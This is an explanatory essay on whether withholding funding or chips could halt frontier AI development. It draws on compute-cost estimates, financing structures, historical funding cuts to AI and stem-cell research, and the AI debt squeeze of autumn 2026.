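# Could cutting off money or chips halt frontier AI, when the methods are already public?

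## What is public and what costs money

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the work of building them. In late 2026 a handful of American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead that work, and several Chinese companies are some months behind. Their models write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. Building one takes knowledge, much of which was published years ago. It also takes specialised chips on an industrial scale, the buildings and electricity to run them, and long series of experiments.

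Nobody can unpublish a paper that thousands of engineers have read. Fewer parties control money and chips, and lenders, governments and chipmakers can all withhold them. People who hope for a halt to frontier AI and investors who fear one are therefore both interested in whether progress would stop if the money or the chips did. People who ask this usually assume that the methods are already public, which is only partly true.

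### Making a model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. They then pretrain the model, a neural network made of layers of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly when the output is wrong. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any task.

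Post-training prepares the base model for use. One part is further training on selected examples. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a rewarded answer. People can supply the reward by rating answers, and in mathematics and programming, software can check the answers instead. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 a growing share of improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Earlier gains came mostly from bigger pretraining runs.

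Outsiders see only the last of many runs. Before that one, developers test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data, and train some models they never release.

All of this uses compute, the computing power that developers need to train, test or run AI models. Compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a run of 10^27 FLOP could train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a million times. The largest run that the research organisation Epoch AI has estimated is Grok 4's, by xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

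Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP to dollars like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price of one chip for one hour

Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Denain and Wu assume that a developer achieves 15 to 35 percent of that peak in pretraining and pays $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25 percent and $2, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. Across their full ranges, the cost varies from about $120 million to $560 million, so dollar figures for training runs have a wide margin of error.

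Compute is only half of the story, because methods improve. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let a model reach the same capability with less compute. A method that halves the compute needed for some result has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Researchers multiply the two quantities together:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

A developer that triples its compute and halves the compute needed for each result has six times the effective compute it had before. If it had kept the same chips, the better methods alone would still have doubled its effective compute. This is the basic reason to doubt that cutting off money would halt frontier AI. But developers find better methods by running experiments, which use compute, so a shortage of chips may also slow the improvement in methods, though the size of this effect is disputed.

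### What is in print and what is not

Nearly all leading models still use the transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input are relevant to which others. Google researchers published the design in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, credits the paper's wide circulation with setting off the development of large language models, including OpenAI's GPT series. Scaling laws are also public. These equations predict how far a model's error will fall as its size, data and compute grow. OpenAI researchers published them in 2020, and DeepMind researchers revised them in 2022. Developers can use them to judge from small, cheap training runs whether an expensive one is worth the money.

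More recent knowledge comes from the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, for example, described in its technical reports the architecture of its models, the volume of text it trained them on and its reinforcement-learning procedure. Such disclosures vary in completeness. Denain and Wu could estimate the training compute of most models from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, but their best estimate for MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 ranged from $5 million to $51 million.

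American laboratories also used to publish openly, partly because academics would not join them otherwise. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the research became commercially valuable. By February 2024, Albergotti reported, leading companies were asking employees to keep results secret and in some cases to stop publishing. Google had disclosed little about how Gemini worked, and OpenAI very little about its most advanced work. Anthropic said it published all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities. Many papers still appeared, but they were less likely to reveal how the best models worked.

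In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had tightened its publication rules further, with a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (cited in Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). One of its researchers said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

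The public record covers the foundations well but includes little of the leading laboratories' work from the last few years. It mostly lacks their current training methods, the make-up of their data, and the engineering skill that keeps a hundred thousand chips working on one job. It also leaves out the variants of a published method that its inventors tried and dropped, so a newcomer may pay to try them again.

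Denain and Wu measure how expensive this searching is. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million, or 10 percent, went on the final training runs of the models it released. Final runs took 22.6 percent of a $141 million budget at MiniMax and 12.3 percent of a $216 million budget at Z.ai. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the experiments' share of FLOP is probably smaller than their share of spending. If most of the spending is exploration, a follower who learns which ideas worked can skip much of it and should put a larger share of its budget into final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and with three companies in the sample, Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

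Secrets also leak through publications, rumours, training on a frontier model's outputs, and study of a model's behaviour for clues to how its makers built it, according to Denain and Wu. Just learning that something is possible helps a rival, which can then concentrate its effort there. Researchers also take unpublished knowledge to other firms when they change jobs. Nolan writes that only a relatively small group has the experience to train frontier models, and that its members move constantly. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, while others founded their own companies.

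A well-funded newcomer could probably build a good model from public knowledge, but to build one of the best it would need to hire experienced people or pay for a lot of trial and error. Chinese developers describe the opposite problem of having the skill but not enough compute. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Lin added that serving customers already took up most of the Chinese companies' compute, which left little for research on the next generation.

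### What the money buys

People most often quote the cost of the final training run. Epoch AI's estimates, which Poleg charts up to July 2026 in *The price of the frontier*, put the most expensive run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. Those estimates spread the purchase price of the chips over their working life and add the cost of energy. At the rental prices above, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1.1 billion.

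Even a billion dollars is modest compared with what the companies spend in a year. Awesome Capital (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute for training models and serving customers. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

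Staff are the second-largest cost, after hardware. A 2024 study by Epoch AI divided the cost of developing a frontier model into hardware (47 to 67 percent), research staff (29 to 49 percent) and energy (2 to 6 percent). Electricity is cheap compared with chips, but sites with a large grid connection and the permits to use it are scarce, so even a developer with enough money may have to wait for one.

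Cloud companies own most of the chips, build data centres around them and rent them out. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* put the large cloud companies' capital spending on AI for that year at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending by all buyers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product.

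At the end of 2025, OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute, and the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, open-weight models and other workloads. Cutting off only the frontier developers would leave many chips with other users.

### Who pays

Anyone who wanted to cut off the money would have to deal with at least five kinds of payer.

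If investors stopped buying its shares, Anthropic would not run short of money for a long time. It has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At its third-quarter rate of spending on compute, that cash would last more than three years with no revenue. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also opened the way to selling shares to the public.

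Lenders care more about predictable repayment than about growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy racks of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt, and the racks serve as collateral. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits when more of these systems go into service, covers any losses remaining after the collateral on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. Lenders with that protection accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the money, while those without it, who are also repaid last, wanted 8.5 percent. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, but that was before lending fell that autumn.

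Parent companies can fund AI from the profits of their other businesses, as Google does for DeepMind and Meta does for its own laboratory. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that Google relies less on debt for its AI construction than the other big cloud companies, so more expensive borrowing would hurt it less than it would hurt its rivals. But in June Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

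Customers have very quickly become a large source of money. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter, well above its compute bill for the same three months, so its customers can pay for the compute at today's scale. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, while revenue in October was running at $81 billion a year. The company has to keep growing, or keep raising money, to honour those contracts.

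Governments are the fifth payer. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource offers academics and startups free computing time, partly from chips and services that companies donate. Researchers told Albergotti in 2024 that it was not enough. More importantly, a government that considers frontier AI a strategic asset might pay for it if private investors withdrew, and banks could not prevent that by refusing to lend.

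### How large a cut, and what would follow

"Cutting off the money" can mean that spending rises more slowly, freezes at its present level, or falls to nothing. These differ more than they seem to, because chips last for years and each year's chips are better value.

The table uses Epoch AI's figures. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. That was three times the total a year earlier, so the equivalent of about 13 million H100s was sold in 2025. The large cloud companies have been raising capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and a dollar has bought roughly 30 percent more computing power each year. The table assumes that these rates apply to the whole market and that no chips wear out. The 20 percent in its second row is arbitrary.

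| Spending on chips after 2025 | Stock after one year (millions of H100 equivalents) | Stock after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 70 percent a year, as before | 50 | 115 |
| Rises 20 percent a year | 41 | 73 |
| Frozen at the 2025 level | 37 | 60 |
| None | 20 | 20 |

On these assumptions, the world's stock would still triple in two years under a freeze. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power sold per quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so a freeze today would start from a higher level than the one assumed here.

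A freeze is harsher for a laboratory that rents its chips. With a fixed budget, its compute grows only as fast as rental prices fall. In the first months of 2026, the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30 percent, so the same budget would have bought less compute than the year before.

Even in the bottom row, 20 million chips keep running. Data centres cost so little to operate once built that ending new construction would not by itself switch anything off. OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. At 25 percent of peak speed, these could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two weeks if they were all in one place and had no customers to serve. In practice they are spread across sites and do serve customers, but the margin is wide. Stopping training altogether would also require cutting operating budgets or ordering the machines switched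 off.

Progress stops if no builder anywhere trains a model more capable than the best existing one. It slows if the frontier still advances but each gain takes longer. It moves if the builders who lose their money or chips fall behind while others carry on the work. One cut to money or chips can have several of these effects at once, depending on which builders one looks at. If companies that depend on credit could no longer get it, Anthropic or OpenAI might slow down while Google, with its own cash flow, took the lead. Their researchers could find work elsewhere, and other builders could rent the chips they gave up.

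## Two earlier funding cuts: AI research after 1966 and US stem-cell grants after 2001

Governments have cut funding before for research whose methods were already public. The American and British governments cut several kinds of AI research between 1966 and the late 1980s, and the slumps that followed are now called AI winters. In 2001 the US government limited its grants for research on human embryonic stem cells. Some researchers in both fields gave up, but others found new funders or moved to related work.

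### Translation and speech

From the 1960s to the 1990s, most American money for AI came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (later DARPA), according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The agency concentrated its early grants on MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, so a policy change there could hurt all the best-known laboratories at once.

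Machine translation lost its funding first. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation asked a scientific panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to assess the research. In 1966, after the government had spent about $20 million, the panel reported that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people did. American funding then dried up, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM. Two decades later, IBM had striking success with translation using statistical methods it had developed for speech recognition.

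DARPA also cut funding for speech recognition. In 1971 it committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand continuous speech, and it intended to fund five more years. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled how to test the systems beforehand, and some DARPA managers judged the programme a failure. The agency dropped the second phase, which would have cost another $15 million at the same rate.

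Companies carried on the work. James and Janet Baker, who were graduate students at Carnegie Mellon during the programme, ignored grammar and meaning and relied on probabilities. Their software compared the sounds it received with a phonetic dictionary and calculated which words were likely to follow one another. They took this approach to IBM in 1975, then to a subsidiary of Exxon, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. IBM also had its own group researching statistical methods, which need a lot of text to learn from. According to Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, IBM found 100 million words in legal documents it had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits.

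The Bakers' program at IBM recognised 1,000 words, but a mainframe took about an hour to decode one sentence. To keep up with a speaker who takes four seconds per sentence, the program had to run about 900 times faster, and probably no speech budget of the 1970s could have bought that speed. DARPA resumed large-scale speech funding in 1984 and gave Dragon a series of contracts from 1986. In 1997 Dragon released a program for ordinary desktop computers that recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Government money helped at the start and end of this period, but most of the wait in between was for cheaper computing, which another $15 million in 1976 would not have supplied.

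### The Lighthill report and DARPA's new conditions

Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to survey AI. His report, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), gave a lay person's view after two months of reading the literature, and the council published it in 1973. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Lighthill approved of work on factory automation and of computer models that helped psychologists and neurologists, but dismissed "pure" research into machine intelligence.

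Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered Lighthill's survey towards its preferred findings. Haigh writes that the survey's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. British AI research shrank to a few universities. The government resumed funding in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme, a response to Japanese plans for advanced computers.

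American researchers faced stricter conditions more than smaller budgets. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to funding basic research with a direct military use. According to the National Research Council, DARPA's payments to its three favoured universities did not "diminish much". But DARPA's managers demanded more interim reports and more tangible results. After Lighthill's survey, an American panel raised similar doubts, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. That hurt SRI, a Californian institute that had built the mobile robot Shakey. SRI researcher Peter Hart turned to programs that helped geologists, then ran an AI laboratory for the oilfield company Schlumberger and later co-founded a start-up.

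Haigh doubts that the 1970s were an AI winter. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The association as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. Membership measures interest, though, and is weak evidence about money or results. A few expensive laboratories seem to have suffered while many more people took up the subject on small budgets.

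### The collapse of the late 1980s

Funding recovered in the 1980s, largely because American politicians feared that Japan would overtake the United States in computing. DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, with plans to spend $1 billion over ten years. Its planned applications included a self-driving land vehicle for the Army. Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Private investors meanwhile backed expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of hand-written rules to imitate a specialist's decisions. Digital Equipment Corporation said two such systems, which helped it configure customers' computers, saved more than $40 million a year.

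Few other customers did as well. Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that programs meant to replace scarce experts needed new experts to maintain them, and that by 1989 Digital itself had 59 technical staff doing this maintenance. Many expert systems also ran on costly specialised machines, which cheaper general-purpose computers soon matched. Start-ups failed, and attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999.

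At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the land vehicle, and its leaders then shifted computer research towards high-performance computing for science. This effectively ended Strategic Computing, but federal AI funding did not stop immediately. DARPA's budget for basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, while its budget for applied AI research rose from $135.5 million to $151 million. The squeeze on basic research continued into the 1990s. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included this research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

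Much of the work survived. Carnegie Mellon's research on self-driving vehicles, which DARPA had funded, became a foundation for later projects. Companies sold rule-based software as "business logic". The US Patent Office issued about 100 AI-related patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, although looser rules on patenting algorithms account for part of the increase. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the slump. Federal funding for computer science as a whole also kept growing, from under $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995 by the National Research Council's count. Researchers who avoided the words "artificial intelligence" could therefore still apply for grants.

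Funders cut AI partly because it had already disappointed them. Translation programs worked badly, expert systems cost too much to maintain, and the Army didn't get its vehicle. So the cuts alone don't explain the slow progress of these decades. They may have slowed the field further, but nobody can know how it would have fared with steady money.

### Neural networks from 1986 to 2012

The history of neural networks shows in more detail how long a published idea can go unused. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the best-known early network, the Mark I Perceptron, with US military money. It connected a 400-pixel camera to eight outputs through one layer of 512 adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. Adding layers removes this limit but makes it harder to tell which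 weights caused an error in the output, because the error could come from any weight along many paths.

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a solution in *Nature* in 1986. Their method, backpropagation, works backwards from the error, layer by layer, to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the error. The computer can then adjust each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Developers of frontier AI still train their models this way.

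From 1986, anyone with access to a university library could read how to train a network with many layers. Mainstream AI departments mostly ignored the method. Their textbooks covered systems built on logic and rules, and a popular one from 1983 had dismissed neural networks in two sentences. Engineers and psychologists continued the work, often calling it machine learning. Hinton, who had studied AI at Edinburgh, left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly in protest at American computer scientists' involvement in missile defence. Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, trained networks to read handwritten digits and developed special chips to run them. The US Postal Service supplied the examples because it wanted to automate ZIP code reading. In 1996 the manufacturer NCR built the technology into machines that read cheques.

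Recognising everyday objects in photographs took far more examples and computing power than recognising the ten digits, and researchers could not afford enough of either until the web filled up with pictures and chips became cheaper. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify what is in a photograph. It easily beat the other entries, some of which used specialised algorithms that their makers had refined for years. Haigh dates the investment boom in machine learning from this and similar victories.

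Money from outside the field had paid for both things the 1986 method lacked, computing power and data. AlexNet ran on graphics processors, which chipmakers had developed to draw the moving images in video games. Like training a neural network, this requires a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Game players had paid for years of improvement in a chip that also suited AI, and a university group could buy it at consumer prices. The photographs used for training were on the web because people had put them there for their own purposes.

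Bigger AI budgets might have shortened the 26 years somewhat, since a rich sponsor could have paid for more special chips or for people to label pictures. But the AI establishment of the 1980s would probably have spent extra money on expert systems. Haigh thinks the slump made the field more varied, because the loss of faith in the dominant approach left room for others. The 26 years are therefore a poor guide to how long a loss of funding by itself delays an idea that is already published.

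### The limits on stem-cell grants

The American stem-cell policy is a better test, because disappointment with the science wasn't why the government limited its grants. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the more than 200 types of cell in the body. When James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin isolated human ones in 1998, biologists immediately saw their value for research and possibly for treatments. But isolating them meant destroying embryos, and Congress had prohibited federal funding for research that destroyed embryos, so Thomson had used money from a biotechnology company, Geron.

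In August 2000, under President Clinton, the National Institutes of Health published guidelines for the first federal grants for embryonic stem-cell research and invited applications. The Bush administration put the guidelines on hold when it took office. In August 2001, President Bush announced that scientists could use federal money to study cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories grow and share) that already existed, but not to create new lines or study any created later. States, companies and donors could still pay for both.

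This was therefore a cut only in comparison with what scientists had expected. It allowed the first federal grants for such work, which came to about $24 million in 2005. But the conditions were an obstacle. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made them of little use for treatments. Scientists with federal money who also wanted to study newer lines needed a separate laboratory and equipment for them. "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field," Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

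Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They used RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, as a comparison because it was a similar field that the policy did not affect. Comparing American output before and after 2001 would not have been enough, because other countries were expanding their science anyway. Researchers had pioneered RNA interference in the United States in 1998, biologists considered it about as important as stem-cell research, and the two fields' methods had so little in common that few scientists could switch between them.

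The next step was to count follow-up research. For stem cells, Furman and colleagues took 16 early papers that the National Institutes of Health had identified as seminal, and for RNA interference they took 51 from a list published by a supplier of laboratory materials. They then counted how often scientists in the United States and elsewhere cited these papers each year up to 2007. Economists call this design difference-in-differences, because it compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. In simplified form, the comparison for each period is:

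relative US output = (US ÷ foreign citations of stem-cell papers) ÷ (US ÷ foreign citations of RNA interference papers)

Suppose there are 100 American citations for every 100 foreign ones in RNA interference, but only 60 in stem cells. Relative US output is then 0.6, a shortfall of 40 percent. The full model also adjusts for the year, the age of each cited paper and how often scientists cite it in general. Before 2001 the American share of citations was similar in the two fields, which makes the comparison more believable.

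Overall, American output was 35 to 40 percent below the level expected without the policy. The shortfall was about 59 percent in 2002 and 2003 but 29 percent from 2004 to 2007, and Furman and colleagues found that it was no longer statistically significant by 2007.

The best-connected scientists led the recovery. Output at the 25 highest-ranked American universities fell short by about 33 percent on average, then recovered almost completely after 2003. At other American institutions the average shortfall was 46 percent, and output had still not fully recovered in 2007. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind in 2001 but showed no significant effect afterwards, while the number written by Americans alone dropped further.

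### Who replaced the federal money

Private money arrived first. Furman and colleagues could not find exact totals, but judged that companies and donors together gave roughly as much as the federal government in the years after 2001. In 2004 Harvard founded a stem-cell institute, which had received about $50 million in donations by 2006 and ran its human embryonic stem-cell work in separate laboratories. Several other universities and hospitals received pledges of more than $10 million each. Elite institutions still took a few years to raise the money, equip the laboratories and produce results, which fits the timing of the recovery.

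Eight states, including California, New Jersey and Massachusetts, also authorised funding. California's commitment was the largest, at $3 billion according to Science 2.0's *The academic biomedical workforce is aging and it will affect academic funding*, an opinion piece hostile to the spending. New Jersey was the first state to pay for research projects, in December 2005, so state money can't have started a recovery that was under way in 2004. By 2007, only a small part of what the states had approved had reached scientists.

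Britain, Israel, Singapore and Sweden allowed research on new stem-cell lines, and Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support. Their budgets were small even by American standards, but an American researcher with a foreign partner could have the restricted part of a project done overseas.

The estimate has some weaknesses. American output was already about 51 percent below expectations in 2001, but Bush announced the policy only that August, and a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Much of the work published that year must have begun before the policy existed. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty about the 2000 election, and concede that uncertainty may have mattered as much as the policy. Their method also misses research that didn't build on the early papers.

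They also compared the United States with other countries. The results show that research shifted abroad, at least for a few years, but don't show how much later the world made any particular discovery. When they used research on animal and adult stem cells as the comparison, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. They suspect that scientists who couldn't get money for work on human embryonic cells had moved into those fields, which changed the comparison group too.

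### Differences from frontier AI

These sums are tiny by present standards. The US government's whole AI research budget for 1988, adjusted for inflation, would pay for about a week of Anthropic's compute at its recent rate of spending. The $50 million that rescued stem-cell research at Harvard would cover about half a day of that compute. A university can find a donor for a laboratory, but a frontier AI company that lost its investors would need a government or one of the world's largest companies to replace them.

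The size of a project also affects how much a researcher can do while waiting for funding to return. A biologist could keep a small project going on private money, and Hinton's students could train a contest-winning network on consumer hardware. AI researchers with similar resources today can still test ideas cheaply, but they can't train a model that competes with the best ones. For this reason, a loss of funding should slow frontier AI more than it slowed either of the older fields.

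Most of the AI cuts came from disappointment, which would affect funding differently from a ban or a credit crisis. Investors everywhere tend to lose faith in a technology at about the same time, as the backers of expert systems did in America. When the US government limited stem-cell grants, scientists, donors and other countries still believed in the work, and funding recovered within a few years. If lenders or regulators cut off frontier AI while its models were still improving and selling, other funders would have a similar reason to step in.

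The customers who pay for better chips have also changed. Neural-network researchers in the 1990s could wait while office workers and game players paid for faster computers. AI companies and their cloud suppliers now buy most of the advanced chips that frontier AI needs. If they stopped buying, Nvidia and its competitors would lose the customers who pay for each new generation, and the price of computing power for AI would probably fall more slowly once other users had taken up the existing chips.

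## The financing squeeze of autumn 2026

Companies around the world issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026, but only $23 billion in September. Mills (2026), in *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking*, cites these Financial Times figures and adds that borrowing now funds about a third of capital spending on AI. Lenders pulled back because they had started to doubt that they would get their money back, not because any government had ordered them to stop.

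The consultancy Gartner estimated that data-centre operators need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their costs and earn a reasonable return, but that customers will pay them no more than $3.6 trillion. These figures come from 赵, in *不只是Coreweave，数据中心债券正遭到“集体抛售”*, a Chinese account of the autumn's bond sales. Gartner also predicted that more than 80 percent of neoclouds, companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out, would stop operating independently by 2030.

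### What lenders and investors did

CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, owed $35.6 billion at the end of June. The bonds it sold that month yielded 9.675 percent at first and about 15 percent by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until the company repays it. The interest payments are fixed, so the yield rises when the price falls. A six-year bond that pays $9.675 a year on each $100 yields 15 percent once its price drops to about $80, and CoreWeave's bonds fell slightly below that. Investors usually take such a price to mean that the company may not repay in full.

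*AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) describes CoreWeave as a kind of early warning for AI investments in general. CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5 percent, then recovered somewhat after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly defended the company. Huang said that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling, which was hard to reconcile with the bond market.

Zhao attributes the sell-off to news that OpenAI had postponed its first public share sale to 2027 and disclosed much lower revenue than investors expected, and that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed. At about the same time, Firmus, an AI cloud company that Nvidia backs, shelved a share offering that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that the bank was tightening credit. About $18 billion of bank loans for a New Mexico data-centre campus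 that Oracle is to use fell to prices that signal stress.

The worry reached the largest companies at the end of October. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported that its cash flow had become more negative, and its shares lost about 12 percent in a day, the worst fall in its history. OpenAI cut the target for its new funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and its expected valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, as Ma reported in *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* (2026). The $10 billion cut equals about ten weeks of OpenAI's planned 2026 compute spending. In the same week, the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, a warning that it might later downgrade the company's debt.

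In December, Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, cut its forecast for capital spending by neoclouds and data-centre developers between 2027 and 2030 from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion. The figures come from a Taipei Times report relayed by 何 (2026) in *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩*. The analysts blamed high interest rates, weak credit markets, and trouble with permits and construction. They also lowered their forecasts for Microsoft by 11 percent and for Amazon by 2 percent. These are forecasts, and the companies haven't yet cut their spending by these amounts.

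The fall in borrowing looks less dramatic over a longer period. By the end of September companies had issued $466 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, compared with $216 billion in all of 2025. The 2025 average was $18 billion a month, so companies borrowed more in September 2026 than in a typical month of 2025. According to 高's *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*, Morgan Stanley's analysts called September a pause and gave three reasons for it: companies had done much of their borrowing early in the year, new data centres faced political resistance, and rising interest rates forced some projects to renegotiate their terms.

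Morgan Stanley earns fees from bond sales, so it has an interest in calling this a pause. But its prediction of more borrowing in the fourth quarter soon looked sound for the strongest companies. In the last week of October, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, and Elon Musk said that SpaceX, another big builder of AI data centres, had closed $40 billion of debt financing. Together they raised almost three times as much in a week as all AI borrowers had in September.

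### From a refused loan to a late model

A neocloud usually finds a customer first, often a laboratory or a large cloud company, and then borrows against the customer's contract and the chips. Until mid-2026 this was fairly easy. Neoclouds could secure contracts and electricity in advance and pay for construction with customer deposits, asset-backed loans and money from active capital markets, as Bloomberg Intelligence's Mandeep Singh explains in 中华网's *AI基建烧钱潮踩刹车了吗 资本开支预测下调40%* (2026). By the end of the year, nearly all these conditions had worsened.

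Some neoclouds now borrow for short periods. Nebius took a 364-day bridge loan from Citigroup, which it has to repay with longer-term borrowing. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports that this refinancing step has stalled. If no long-term lender appears, a neocloud with such a loan has to sell shares or assets, or stop paying its builders and chip suppliers. The data centre then opens late, and the laboratory that meant to rent it has to postpone experiments, use fewer chips for a training run, or take chips away from paying customers.

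Lenders do more harm to a neocloud by refusing to lend than by charging a high interest rate, because a neocloud that can't borrow at all has no chips to rent out. Suppose a neocloud borrows $10 billion for chips and repays it in equal instalments over five years. At 9.675 percent it pays about $2.6 billion a year, and at 15 percent about $3.0 billion, or 14 percent more. It could pass that increase on to its customers, because rents for older Nvidia chips rose by 30 to 50 percent in a single quarter.

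If the chip research firm SemiAnalysis is right, laboratories will notice the squeeze of autumn 2026 about a year later and feel it most after two or three years. On November 13 the firm lowered its estimates of worldwide spending on AI chips. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) summarises the changes. The estimate for 2026 hardly moved, but the one for 2027 fell by 19 percent to $627 billion, and the one for 2029 fell by 41 percent to $796 billion.

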